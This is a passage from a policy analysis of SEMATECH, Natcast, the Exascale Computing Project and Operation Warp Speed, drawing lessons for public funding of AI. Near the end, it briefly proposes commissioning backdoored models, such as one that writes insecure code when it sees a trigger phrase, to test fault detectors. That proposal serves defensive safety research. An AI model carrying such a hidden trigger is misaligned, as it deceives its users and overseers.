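RE is a company's "effective" research, RI is what it spends on its own research, and RS is the sum of all members' dues. The subsidy rate, λ, is 1 when the government matches the dues dollar for dollar. θ is the value to the company of a dollar of joint research compared with a dollar of its own. With 14 identical members that each pay 1% of sales, and a full federal match, each can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without reducing its effective research. After dues, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. Each member therefore saves money if a dollar of joint research is worth more to it than about four cents of its own. Without the subsidy, the threshold would be about seven cents, which is still low.

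If the commitment hypothesis alone were true, members' total spending could have risen by at most their dues, about $100 million a year.

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members, before and after the consortium began. They used the published accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, which gave them 689 observations from 1970 to 1993, each covering one company in one year. Their regression controlled for permanent differences between companies, industry-wide conditions in each year, the company's age, and its research spending the year before.

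In the raw figures, members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The difference in growth remained after adjustments that allowed for newer companies doing more research than those they replaced. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, depending on the method and the years included.

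Irwin and Klenow then took 1.4 percentage points as a typical estimate and applied it to 1991, when the members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. By that estimate, the members would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH, or $2.5 billion in total, so the consortium reduced their own spending by about 12%. Irwin and Klenow's figure of 9% is for all the companies in the sample, including non-members. Both figures depend on the assumption that the consortium had no effect on non-members' research or on anyone's sales.

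Members' profits also rose relative to non-members', which fits the sharing hypothesis, but the estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful. The economists also surveyed all 14 current and former members, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

This finding calls for caution, partly because the sample included only six of the 14 members. It left out companies such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, whose main business was not chips. Members had also chosen to join, and might have spent less anyway. If non-members did extra research to keep up, the comparison would overstate SEMATECH's effect on members' spending. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 National Academies paper, calls the measured effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh about the statistical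 significance, since the four main estimates are between about 2.6 and 3.8 times their standard errors, but six companies are a small sample for judging an industry.

Other evidence also favours the sharing hypothesis. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Companies have the strongest reason to pay for that kind of work themselves. When DARPA proposed funding individual projects in 1992, SEMATECH's officials objected that this would shift money to research whose results would take ten years to become usable. Members also kept paying after federal funding ended, although by then they had a facility that the government had helped to build.

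The equipment contracts are the best argument on the other side. Irwin and Klenow accept that the contracts fit the commitment hypothesis fairly well, because better machines eventually reached companies that had paid nothing. In a shorter article, *Sematech* (1996), they point out that a significant part of what a company learns by making chips spreads to other companies, which may justify public support for research on manufacturing. But the departing members complained about the equipment contracts, and some members least wanted to fund this work even though it had the best claim to public money.

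The consortium may still have been worthwhile. If the sharing hypothesis is right, the industry got the same knowledge for about $300 million a year less, a considerable saving even after deducting the government's $100 million. But very little of the research was additional, and the companies could have made most of the saving without public money. They might never have agreed to work together, though, if the government had not offered to pay half. The study cannot settle that, because it compares members with non-members rather than with an unsubsidized consortium.

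### Did SEMATECH rescue the industry?

The American industry recovered, and SEMATECH has often received part of the credit. One member told Irwin and Klenow that it was "a key ingredient in the resurgence". Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

In 1992 GAO reached a favourable but narrower conclusion, that SEMATECH had shown a consortium could improve an industry's technology while the government looked after public money properly. The consortium was on schedule to make advanced chips using only American equipment by the end of that year. This would bring American equipment level with Japan's, which fell short of SEMATECH's original goal of world leadership. Japanese factories would still have lower costs because fewer of their chips were faulty. Much of GAO's evidence came from interviews with members and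 suppliers, who had reasons to want the grant to continue. GAO's *Federal Research*, a separate progress report published that July, found that American companies seemed to have stopped losing market share, but that it was unclear how much SEMATECH had contributed.

The timing casts doubt on the stronger claim. Profits across the American industry began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started. It takes years for a better machine to be developed, tested, bought and installed before it affects a chipmaker's profits.

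Irwin and Klenow name three other causes that could explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. In 1986 Japan had signed a trade agreement that limited the sale of its chips at very low prices and was supposed to open the Japanese market to foreign suppliers. The chip market was also shifting from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, to microprocessors, where Intel and other American companies led. The trade agreement also raised the price of memory chips, which gave South Korean companies such as Samsung a better chance to enter that market. By the early 1990s they were taking sales from the Japanese companies that had driven most American firms out of it.

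SEMATECH probably helped the equipment suppliers. It gave them money and a common set of tests, and it persuaded chipmakers to tell them how their machines performed in use. Of the 26 supplier executives GAO interviewed, 23 said that relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. But the industry would very likely have recovered without SEMATECH, helped by Intel's microprocessors and a weaker dollar, neither of which was due to the consortium.

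### What competitors will share

The members shared what they called "precompetitive" information, including how well machines worked, how to test them, how to find the causes of faulty chips, and what standards software and equipment should follow. They kept their product designs to themselves. Customers choose a processor for its speed, price and compatibility, which depend heavily on the design, and don't care who tested the machine that etched it.

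Tools were also easier to share because the companies bought them from the same suppliers. If Intel helped fix a machine, the supplier would probably sell the improvement to Motorola eventually, so Intel lost little by cooperating from the start. Several members told GAO that, once they began talking, they found they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

Manufacturing processes fell in between. A company could gain a real advantage from how it combined and adjusted several hundred steps, even if it used the same machines as everyone else. SEMATECH's first plan was mostly about processes, and its later work with suppliers required members to reveal less about their processes.

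Some AI work resembles the chip companies' tools. Large developers all need to keep tens of thousands of chips running together, recover from hardware failures during a training run, and move data between machines quickly. They buy much of the equipment from the same few suppliers. Safety tests and defences against theft are also comparable to the tools. A model's weights and much of its training data correspond to the product design.

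AI developers have more to lose by sharing their training methods than chipmakers do by sharing their manufacturing processes. An AI company that learned a competitor's training methods, and had similar data and computing power, could produce much the same model, whereas a chipmaker that learned a competitor's manufacturing process would still have to design a good chip. This difference gives AI developers a further reason not to build a frontier model together.

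Safety research has a better claim to subsidy than most of what SEMATECH did, because a good method for testing or controlling a model benefits everyone, including companies that did not pay for it. But if AI companies set up a joint safety laboratory, they might cut their own safety teams, much as SEMATECH's members seem to have cut their own research. While repeating a test of an etching machine is mostly a waste of money, repeating a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a useful check on the first result. A government that paid for a joint laboratory might want members to promise to maintain their own research spending, which SEMATECH never required.

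### Natcast and the new chip centre

Congress returned to the idea in the 2020s, after a chip shortage. A defence law for fiscal year 2021 required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run as a public-private consortium, to research and prototype advanced chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for this and related research, in addition to $39 billion for factories.

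The department chose a new nonprofit organisation, Natcast, to run the centre, and awarded it $7.4 billion in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members. Natcast awarded $825 million for a New York facility to work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. It also planned a prototyping facility in Arizona and a centre for chip design. Paying members would have been able to use the equipment, join research projects and apply for funding.

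In August 2025, the department told Natcast that its agreement was void. It said it had consulted the Justice Department and concluded that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. According to Particle.news' *Commerce Voids $7.4 Billion Natcast Deal, Shifts Chip Center Operations to NIST*, the department objected that the government had created a corporation to act on its behalf without specific permission from Congress, contrary to the Government Corporation Control Act. Natcast dismissed all its employees and closed the following month. The department recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for costs such as leases. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change.

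The legal objection was specific to Natcast, but the department's other decisions suggest it was not the only reason. In December 2025 it ended a $285 million award for a different chip research institute, which had more than 100 members, because the work did not match the administration's priorities. It also let the programme's industry advisory committee lapse.

SEMATECH was better protected than Natcast against a change of government. Its members paid half the cost from the beginning, chose the research and supplied most of the technical staff, so they had a working consortium to continue when the federal money ended. Natcast relied on a single very large federal award and had not yet opened its main facilities. A public AI consortium that took several years to build would face the same risk if its companies had put in little of their own money.

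In April 2026 the Commerce Department published a new charter under which it will run the centre itself. By May its officials had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are expected to take part under the law. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements and recommended that the department write one, which it agreed to do.

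Most of the new money is going to individual companies. By mid-July the Department of Commerce had made three awards totaling $900 million, all in return for shares in the companies, and had announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. In July it also announced letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million for chip research, again in return for minority stakes. The largest share, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries for optical connections between AI processors. On 22 October 2026, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) announced up to $389 million more for four companies that work on semiconductors for energy.

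## The Exascale Computing Project: paying vendors to build faster supercomputers

The Energy Department funded chip research because it wanted to buy the results, a simpler reason than SEMATECH's members had. Its laboratories use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, the climate and fusion reactors, and by 2011 it was planning for an exascale machine, one that could do 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second (an exaflop). Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed in 2022. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, reached it in 2024, six years after Argonne had first expected to have its new machine.

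### An exaflop for 20 megawatts

For decades, chipmakers had made chips faster without using more power by shrinking the transistors. By the early 2010s this no longer worked, and an exascale machine built in the usual way would have needed far more electricity than a laboratory could supply. *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2011 the department asked industry for an exaflop in 2019 or 2020, from computing hardware that drew no more than 20 megawatts. The department also asked for 300 petaflops (0.3 exaflops) on less regular problems, so that a machine designed for a single speed test would not qualify. Martin Marietta had similarly tuned DARPA's driverless vehicle to its demonstrations.

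The department doubted that commercial demand alone would produce the technology it needed in time, so it paid for three things. It funded research at the companies that might later bid to build the machines. It funded software and scientific applications that could use them, since a program written for an older computer would leave most of a new one's capacity unused. It also bought the machines, through separate competitions. The Exascale Computing Project, which began in 2016, covered the research and software but not the purchases.

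*DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) puts the project's total cost at $1,812.3 million, including contingency. Only about 15% of this went to vendor research. Most of the rest paid for scientists and programmers, largely at the national laboratories.

### The PathForward contracts

The department had started with four smaller rounds of vendor research. According to the Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, the department awarded about $197 million between 2012 and 2015 for work on processors, memory and the networks that connect them.

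PathForward, the fifth and largest round, followed in June 2017. The Department of Energy (2017) announced $258 million over three years for AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to pay at least 40% of their projects' total cost, so the total was at least $430 million ($258 million ÷ 0.6), of which they paid at least $172 million.

The programme later grew. In the retrospective *Exascale Computing Project*, Kothe (2025), who directed the project for most of its life, puts the federal contribution at over $280 million across four years and the companies' share at 40% to 50%. That implies a total of roughly $470 million to $560 million.

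Each company in PathForward had its own contract, whereas SEMATECH had rivals do research together. Specialists from the laboratories followed each company's work and tracked its milestones. The laboratories' full simulation codes were too large for chip designers to learn, so the laboratories supplied small "proxy" programs that made similar demands on a processor and its memory. Companies could run these on simulations of chips that had not yet been built.

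This contact changed some designs. AMD had planned to add a larger, slower memory alongside its fast memory, and it asked the department's programmers to identify the data they used most so that the fast memory could hold it. They often picked data that the processor was already keeping in its small on-chip memory, so placing it in the fast memory made little difference. The programmers would also have had to restructure their code. AMD dropped the slower memory from its design in about 2014, partly for these reasons and partly because it doubted that the technology would be commercially ready.

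### What the companies kept and what they sold

In return for paying their share, the companies kept the intellectual property. Hal Finkel, a department official, said the department wanted technologies that were "first of a kind but not one of a kind", meaning products that other customers would also buy. The department got the chance to buy better machines sooner.

AMD's results are the best documented. In 2012 it envisioned a single package that combined ordinary processor cores with graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. An exascale machine would have needed over 100,000 of these packages. AMD revised the idea several times, then put the two kinds of chip in separate packages for Frontier, where each of the 9,408 nodes (individual computers) has one ordinary processor and four MI250X accelerators. AMD later released a combined package, the MI300A, which powers El Capitan,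 the department's third exascale machine, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AMD also studied optical links between chips, as well as memory that could do calculations itself, but neither technology was ready for the first exascale machines.

Cray, which HPE bought in 2019, developed the Slingshot network and the Shasta system design used in all three machines. Intel spent some of its funding on DAOS, the open-source storage system in Aurora. IBM and Nvidia also received funding, but none of the three machines uses their processors.

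Vendors would probably have developed much of this technology anyway. Before its first award, AMD already sold a combined processor for consumer computers and was well along in developing the stacked memory that its accelerators use. Nvidia's Matthew Bolitho said that PathForward gave his company "a mandate to do work now" on technologies it had been considering for later. Scott Pakin of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought that some vendors, especially the smaller ones, tried ideas they might otherwise never have pursued, while the larger ones explored their ideas earlier than planned. The funding therefore seems mainly to have sped up the work, which was useful to a department with a deadline.

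Almost all the evidence for even that comes from people who gave out the money or received it. The laboratories that supervised the contracts also wrote the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*, which concluded that PathForward had met its goals. Nobody seems to have compared funded and unfunded companies, as Irwin and Klenow did for SEMATECH, and a comparison group would be hard to find because so many of the main American vendors were in the programme.

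At least one benefit reached the companies' competitors. AMD and the national laboratories studied how memory failed in working supercomputers, and the research helped AMD and the memory industry agree on a standard way to correct errors in HBM3, a type of stacked memory. The standard also benefits companies that only want to sell AI chips.

### Frontier arrives and Aurora slips

Frontier reached 1.1 exaflops on the TOP500 list of June 2022. The list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, a test that times them on a huge set of linear equations. Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts, or 19.2 per exaflop, which narrowly met the target of 2011. (The project's own article gives a more flattering 14.5 megawatts per exaflop but does not explain the figure.)

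Whether Frontier was late depends on which plan it is measured against. It missed the original request's target of 2019 or 2020. By 2016 the department was aiming for 2023, but it then moved the target up to 2021. Frontier missed that date by a few months, and the project's teams did not all have access to the full machine until April 2023.

Aurora's development went much worse. Under the original 2015 contract, Intel was to deliver a 180-petaflop machine in 2018, according to *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* (Coghlan, 2019). Intel's chip for it ran late, and in 2017 the department told Argonne to plan for an exascale machine in 2021 instead. The Next Platform, a trade publication, puts the original price at $200 million and the new one at $500 million. Intel then had trouble with the manufacturing process for the new chips as well. It finished installing the hardware in June 2023, and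 in May 2024 Aurora ran at 1.012 exaflops on 87% of its nodes. Argonne opened it to all researchers in January 2025.

Intel took a $300 million write-off in 2021, so the company apparently bore part of the cost of Aurora's delay. The Department of Energy was also protected because it had ordered machines with different chips. When Intel's chips ran late, DatacenterDynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer* reported that Frontier, which used AMD chips, would replace Aurora as the first exascale machine.

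PathForward's milestones did not reveal this in advance. The six companies, including Intel, met all 267 milestones. These covered research, but Intel's problems were in manufacturing, which the contracts did not control.

### The closing reviews

External reviewers agreed in April 2024 that the project had met its targets, was within budget and was ready to close. Its teams had gotten access to the exascale machines later than planned, so the project needed two three-month extensions, which added about $58 million to its baseline budget, but it still finished below its approved total.

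The most demanding target was for at least six of 11 scientific applications to do 50 times as much useful work as at the start, which is roughly the ratio between an exaflop and the 20-petaflop machines of 2012. Ten reached it. The gains that Diachin reported ranged from about 70 times to nearly 3,500 times. Most of the larger gains must have come from better software, since the hardware alone could not account for them. Another 14 applications only had to run a demanding problem chosen for each of them. At least half had to succeed, and 12 did.

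These results are good, although the pass marks were low. But the reviewers checked the project against its own plan, and Kothe's account is more useful for judging whether that plan was right. He estimates that formal project management, which the department normally uses for construction, added perhaps 10% to the cost and time. Some staff came to treat the 2016 statement of needs as "Commandments", and the project's leaders spent two or three months preparing for each review.

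That statement predated the rise of large language models. Kothe thinks the project spent less than 5% of its money, or under about $90 million, on AI, and he calls this a missed opportunity. His team took six months to persuade the sponsors to start formal AI work. It then offered eight laboratories $500,000 each and told them to organise themselves, which he says worked. He also asks whether the project should have run longer and cost more to make room for AI. A clear target had kept thousands of people working on the same thing for seven years, but it also made it hard to change course when the field changed.

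The department had no formal successor ready when the project ended. An advisory committee had recommended a permanent programme to maintain the software (ASCAC, 2020), but a collection of smaller awards followed instead. About half the application teams kept 50% or more of their previous funding. Kothe regrets that PathForward had no immediate successor, although Oak Ridge planned a new series of vendor contracts, called New Frontiers, to run until 2030.

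The project also promised to maintain American leadership. A year after Frontier's record, the same committee concluded that the United States was no longer the clear leader, because Japan, the European Union and China had comparable machines (ASCAC, 2023). By early 2025 the department owned the three fastest machines on the TOP500 list, but the list includes only computers whose owners submit results.

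### Why a target worked here

Strategic Computing could only set substitute targets for machine intelligence, such as a vehicle's speed on a test road. The Energy Department could directly specify the computing speed it wanted, because an exaflop has an agreed definition and LINPACK measures it. The laboratories also had decades of experience using faster computers to produce better simulations. Engineers could calculate how far they were from the target, even though they did not know exactly how to reach it.

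The department also intended to buy at least two exascale machines. The Exascale Computing Project's *PathForward* says that the research was meant to make companies confident enough to include ambitious technology in their bids. No company was guaranteed a sale, which kept some competition. A company that lost could still use its research in other products.

A sponsor of frontier AI could set an equally precise target for the amount of compute in a training run. The target would be easy to check, but it would be a poor measure of what the model could do. The Energy Department faced a milder version of this problem and set separate targets for its applications, which it could do because its scientists already knew which problems they wanted to solve.

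### Why Frontier is not a frontier AI cluster

Simulations usually need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and gives about 16 significant digits. A simulation of the weather or an explosion repeats its calculations over many small steps, so rounding errors can build up. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, commonly 16 or 8 bits long, which chips can process faster and with less energy.

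The same machine therefore has two very different speeds. In May 2024 Frontier's score was 1.19 exaflops on LINPACK but 10.2 on a related test that allows shorter numbers. At the higher speed, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for Grok 4 would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.02 × 10¹⁹ per second) ≈ 4.9 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months. In double precision they would take over 13 years. Even 19 months is optimistic, because a real training run would probably not match the test's speed.

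Frontier and Aurora also have far fewer chips than the 100,000 AI chips that could do the Grok 4 calculation in about five months. Frontier has 37,632 accelerators and Aurora has 63,744, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Aurora Supercomputer Achieves Exascale Capacity*. Frontier's 21 megawatts is also less than half the power of the 50-megawatt site that Lockwood thinks industry would consider small.

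The largest obstacle may be that other people need Frontier. By the end of 2023, 361 users from the Exascale Computing Project had used about 10.1 million node-hours on it, equal to running the whole machine for 45 days. The hypothetical training run would need about 128 million, nearly 13 times as much, and everyone else would have to wait until it finished. El Capitan is even less available because it is used for classified work on nuclear weapons.

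Scientific supercomputers can train smaller models. Argonne planned to use Aurora for scientific language models, and the department has since ordered new laboratory systems built with Nvidia and AMD. But to train a frontier model, the government would need a different machine or would have to reserve one of these for a single project.

Frontier AI development might not need another PathForward. In *Precision at Scale*, AMD claims that other vendors now give high-precision computing a lower priority than AI. AMD has an interest in saying so, since it sells chips for both, but the claim is plausible given the demand for AI chips. It strengthens the case for subsidising chips for simulation. The case for subsidising AI chips is much weaker, because chipmakers already have a strong incentive to do the research themselves. The four largest buyers planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, mostly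 on data centres, and PathForward's $258 million in 2017 is less than 0.04% of that.

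## Operation Warp Speed: many contracts for one known product

The Energy Department waited more than a decade for an exascale computer, but in 2020 the government wanted a COVID-19 vaccine within months. On 15 May it announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine for emergency use 210 days later. Companies had started work on vaccines before the programme began, and the government spent most of the federal money on buying vaccines early and in bulk. At least one economist has since called for a similar AI programme.

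### Doing everything at once

A vaccine maker normally tests for safety on a small group, then for effectiveness on larger ones, and waits for approval before starting full production, because a factory for a failed vaccine is worth very little. Waiting can add years. Under Warp Speed, the government took on much of the financial risk so that companies could take these steps at the same time.

General Gustave Perna, who helped to lead the programme, described it to the Senate in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021). Officials looked for candidates with promising early data whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They planned to back two candidates on each of four technologies, but ended up backing six candidates on three technologies. Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make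 a piece of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognise. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi made the viral protein in a factory and added a substance that strengthens the immune response.

Some invented numbers show why it helped to use different technologies. If each of six vaccines had a one-in-three chance of working, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one worked would be

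1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%.

If the two vaccines using each technology always succeeded or failed together, the government would have only three independent bets, and the probability of at least one success would fall to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

Companies prepared the sites for their large trials while they were still applying to start the small ones. Each large trial was designed for 30,000 to 50,000 people. The organisers used daily forecasts of the epidemic to choose the sites, since a trial can measure protection only after enough participants have caught the disease. The companies also agreed to measure their results in the same way. In *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), GAO found that every company still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small number of people before it moved to large trials.

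Meanwhile the government paid to build or refit factories, train staff and stock up on vials and syringes for vaccines that might never work. Staff at one plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Officials gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have its orders filled first. They also helped foreign technicians get visas to install equipment. Military planners rehearsed distribution with the states every week, and deliveries of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation.

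### What each company received

By November 2020 the government had awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for the development, manufacture or purchase of an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). Much of this was advance purchase, in which a buyer commits before the product exists. The table separates the first orders from development funding. The development figures for Janssen and AstraZeneca come from GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021).

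| Company | Federal money for development | First order, 100 million doses | When the government paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | None | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation |
| Moderna | $430 million at first | $1.2 billion | At milestones |
| Janssen | $1.1 billion by March 2021 | $1.0 billion | At milestones |
| AstraZeneca | $126 million | $1.2 billion | At milestones |
| Novavax | Partly within the order | $1.6 billion | At milestones |
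| Sanofi | An earlier HHS award, and partly within the order | $1.8 billion | At milestones |

Pfizer agreed to sell its doses for $19.50 each, and the government owed nothing until the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer therefore bore the risk of failure. In return, it limited officials' involvement, and they had no right to station an observer in its plants. Its partner BioNTech, however, had support from the German government (Petrie-Flom Center, 2023).

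The other five companies received money as they reached milestones, without having to win authorisation first. Moderna earned $12.25 a dose on its first order, plus a $3 bonus for winning authorisation by the end of January 2021. *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) puts Moderna's total at $2.48 billion, including research. On that basis, its first 100 million doses cost the government nearly $25 each, although every later dose also relied on that research.

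Three of the six vaccines had US authorisation by March 2021, and Novavax's followed in 2022. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's never received it. The first orders for those two vaccines alone came to $3 billion. The government placed them because it could not know in advance which vaccines would succeed, and the cost seems reasonable in a pandemic.

### A consortium that did no joint research

The first orders to Pfizer, Janssen, Novavax and Sanofi went through a consortium that was only a pool of suppliers. Advanced Technology International (ATI), a firm that manages such pools, ran it. In 2016 the Army had signed a 20-year agreement, with a $10 billion ceiling, for medical defence against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Because this was an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules, the Army could add vaccine projects to it without renegotiating every term.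 The Army chose the winners, while ATI handled the paperwork and signed the project agreements on the government's behalf.

HHS needed the Army's help partly because its own power to use these agreements stopped at advanced development and because it had too few contracting staff.

Six of the vaccine agreements took a median of 54 days from solicitation to award, compared with nearly 10 months for 11 earlier Defense Department prototype agreements and about 9 months for 129 ordinary weapons contracts. The earlier prototype agreements were no faster than the weapons contracts, so the legal form cannot explain much of the difference. The emergency and the existing agreement with the consortium probably mattered more. Moderna's vaccine, which the government funded through ordinary procurement contracts, received authorisation only a week after Pfizer's.

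Some of the speed came from weaker checks. Congress had relaxed the rules in March 2020, so the Army's senior procurement executive, instead of an under secretary, could approve the Defense Department's five vaccine agreements. The department notified the congressional defence committees within a week after each award instead of 30 days before it. The Army made its awards to Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca before it had settled terms such as the total cost and parts of the clinical trials. Settling those terms took two to five months. An earlier HHS agreement with AstraZeneca did not settle the government's intellectual property rights.

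Federal records also made it hard to see where the money went. The federal spending database listed ATI as the recipient of $7.2 billion, but ATI kept about 0.12%, or under $9 million, and nearly all the rest went to five drug companies that the database did not name. Agencies had also failed to identify at least $1.6 billion of their other transaction agreements as COVID-related. The Army had not documented whether ATI's work came too close to decisions that only officials may make. DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency, per GAO* (2022) reported that the department was still not adequately tracking awards made through third parties.

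The government gained little control over the vaccines themselves. Officials told GAO that most of the intellectual property predated the programme, so the government mainly received manufacturing data, without the formulas. All the companies except Pfizer agreed to license another manufacturer if they went bankrupt, or if they could not supply enough doses and decided to stop production. The clause did not apply if a company sharply raised its price. Knowledge Ecology International (2020), an advocacy group, examined four COVID-19 agreements and argued that they limited or removed the usual public safeguards for federally funded inventions.

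Defence officials expected competition between vaccines to keep prices down. But by early 2023, Moderna was planning to raise its price by nearly 400%. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, treats this as a reason for the government to set conditions before it pays.

### What the programme added

Researchers had already done much of the slow work on COVID-19 vaccines when the administration announced Warp Speed. Sceptics pointed out at the time that nobody had ever developed and approved a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years, according to BioCentury. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* describes decades of earlier research on stabilising mRNA and on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny particles of fat that carry it into cells. Government and university scientists had also learned from an earlier coronavirus how to hold the spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies.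 In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) found in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* that the US government spent at least $31.9 billion on these vaccines between 1985 and March 2022. Only $337 million of that, about 1%, came before the pandemic. After it began, the government spent $29.2 billion on buying vaccines, $2.2 billion on clinical trials and $108 million on manufacturing and science. The early spending was probably worth far more than its 1% share, because without it there would have been no vaccines to buy.

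The first human trials began in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed. Pfizer won the first authorisation without federal development money, so at least one vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without the programme. Pfizer still benefited from a guaranteed order and priority access to supplies. The programme did more to increase the number of vaccines and doses. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, would have struggled to pay for a large trial and mass production at the same time.

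The supply still fell short of what officials had promised. HHS stated a goal of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. In February 2021, Perna described the objective as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough for 300 million people by mid-2021, which was much closer to what had happened. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January. By late March, health workers had given about 148 million, which was remarkably fast despite the shortfall.

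### The proposal for an AI version

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that a government-run Manhattan Project is unrealistic because the best researchers now work for a few private companies. He adds that these companies do not coordinate with one another and have little experience defending against foreign spies. Laye wants the government to define the goal and the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and provide security. His goal is an automated AI researcher that could fit ten years of AI progress into one. He is certain that a well-coordinated effort would achieve this within a year.

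The point about security is a good one, and an automated researcher is a more specific goal than AGI, but it is still much harder to test than a vaccine. The FDA had said that a COVID-19 vaccine should be at least 50% effective, which a trial can measure directly. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 5 in a vaccinated group of the same size, the vaccine is 95% effective, which is roughly how effective the first two COVID-19 vaccines were in trials.

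Officials would have no placebo group against which to measure a tenfold increase in the speed of research. They would have to know how fast the field would have moved otherwise and agree on what counts as a year of progress. They could write substitute tests, but companies would then train their models to pass them. The FDA decides whether a vaccine works and is safe enough to release, but no American regulator has that power over frontier models.

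A vaccine also has a fixed purpose, whereas people use the same frontier model to write software, answer customers and plan experiments. A model that is safe for one of these uses may be dangerous for another. Laye's automated researcher could help build its own successors, so many of the hardest safety questions would begin once the programme had declared success.

The third difference is that AI developers already have customers and investors who pay for their work without a comparable federal promise. Few private customers would have ordered hundreds of millions of doses of a vaccine before its trials ended, so the government's promise to buy them changed what companies could afford to do. An advance purchase of a frontier model would largely pay companies for work they would do anyway. Much of Warp Speed's benefit also came from manufacturing, whereas a developer can copy a finished model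 almost for free. Running the copies takes a lot of chips, but companies are already buying those with private money.

Parallel bets are more promising. The leading AI companies compete hard but use broadly similar methods, so they could all reach the same limit, just as two vaccines based on one technology could fail for the same reason. A few federal projects on very different approaches, such as Laye's projects at laboratories and start-ups, could reduce that risk at low cost. They would look more like ordinary DARPA research than Warp Speed, because nobody could say in advance what result the government should promise to buy.

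### AI goals that would fit

The method suits a narrower product that officials can test and that private customers would not buy in sufficient quantity. Security tools are probably the best example. An agency that wanted to prevent the theft of model weights could fund five or six different designs and have an independent team attack each one within a fixed budget and time limit. It could promise beforehand to buy the surviving designs for the government's own data centres. AI companies already pay for some protection, so some of this work would happen anyway. But if a foreign government stole a dangerous model, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so companies probably spend less on preventing theft than the public would want.

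Some safety research would also suit this approach. An agency could commission models with hidden faults, such as one that writes insecure software whenever it sees a certain phrase. It could offer to pay for a method that found at least 90% of the faulty models while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the sound ones. The testers would have to keep the faults secret and change them between rounds, or contractors would build a detector that worked only on the test. Even a good detector of planted faults might miss those that arise by accident in training. Vaccines had a milder version of this problem, and by February 2021 the FDA was already assessing whether the authorised ones worked against new strains. Ordinary grants would better suit research on safety problems that still lack an agreed test.

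Either kind of payment used in 2020 could work. A large company could accept Pfizer's terms, paying for its own research and selling the result if it passed. A start-up or university team would need payments along the way, as Moderna did, and the government would lose some of that money when a design failed. The government would also have to settle the rights before it paid anything. If one AI developer owned the best safety test, its competitors might have to buy it or do without, and a licensing clause like the one used in 2020 would not help them if the owner raised the price.

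## The Genesis Mission and its consortium

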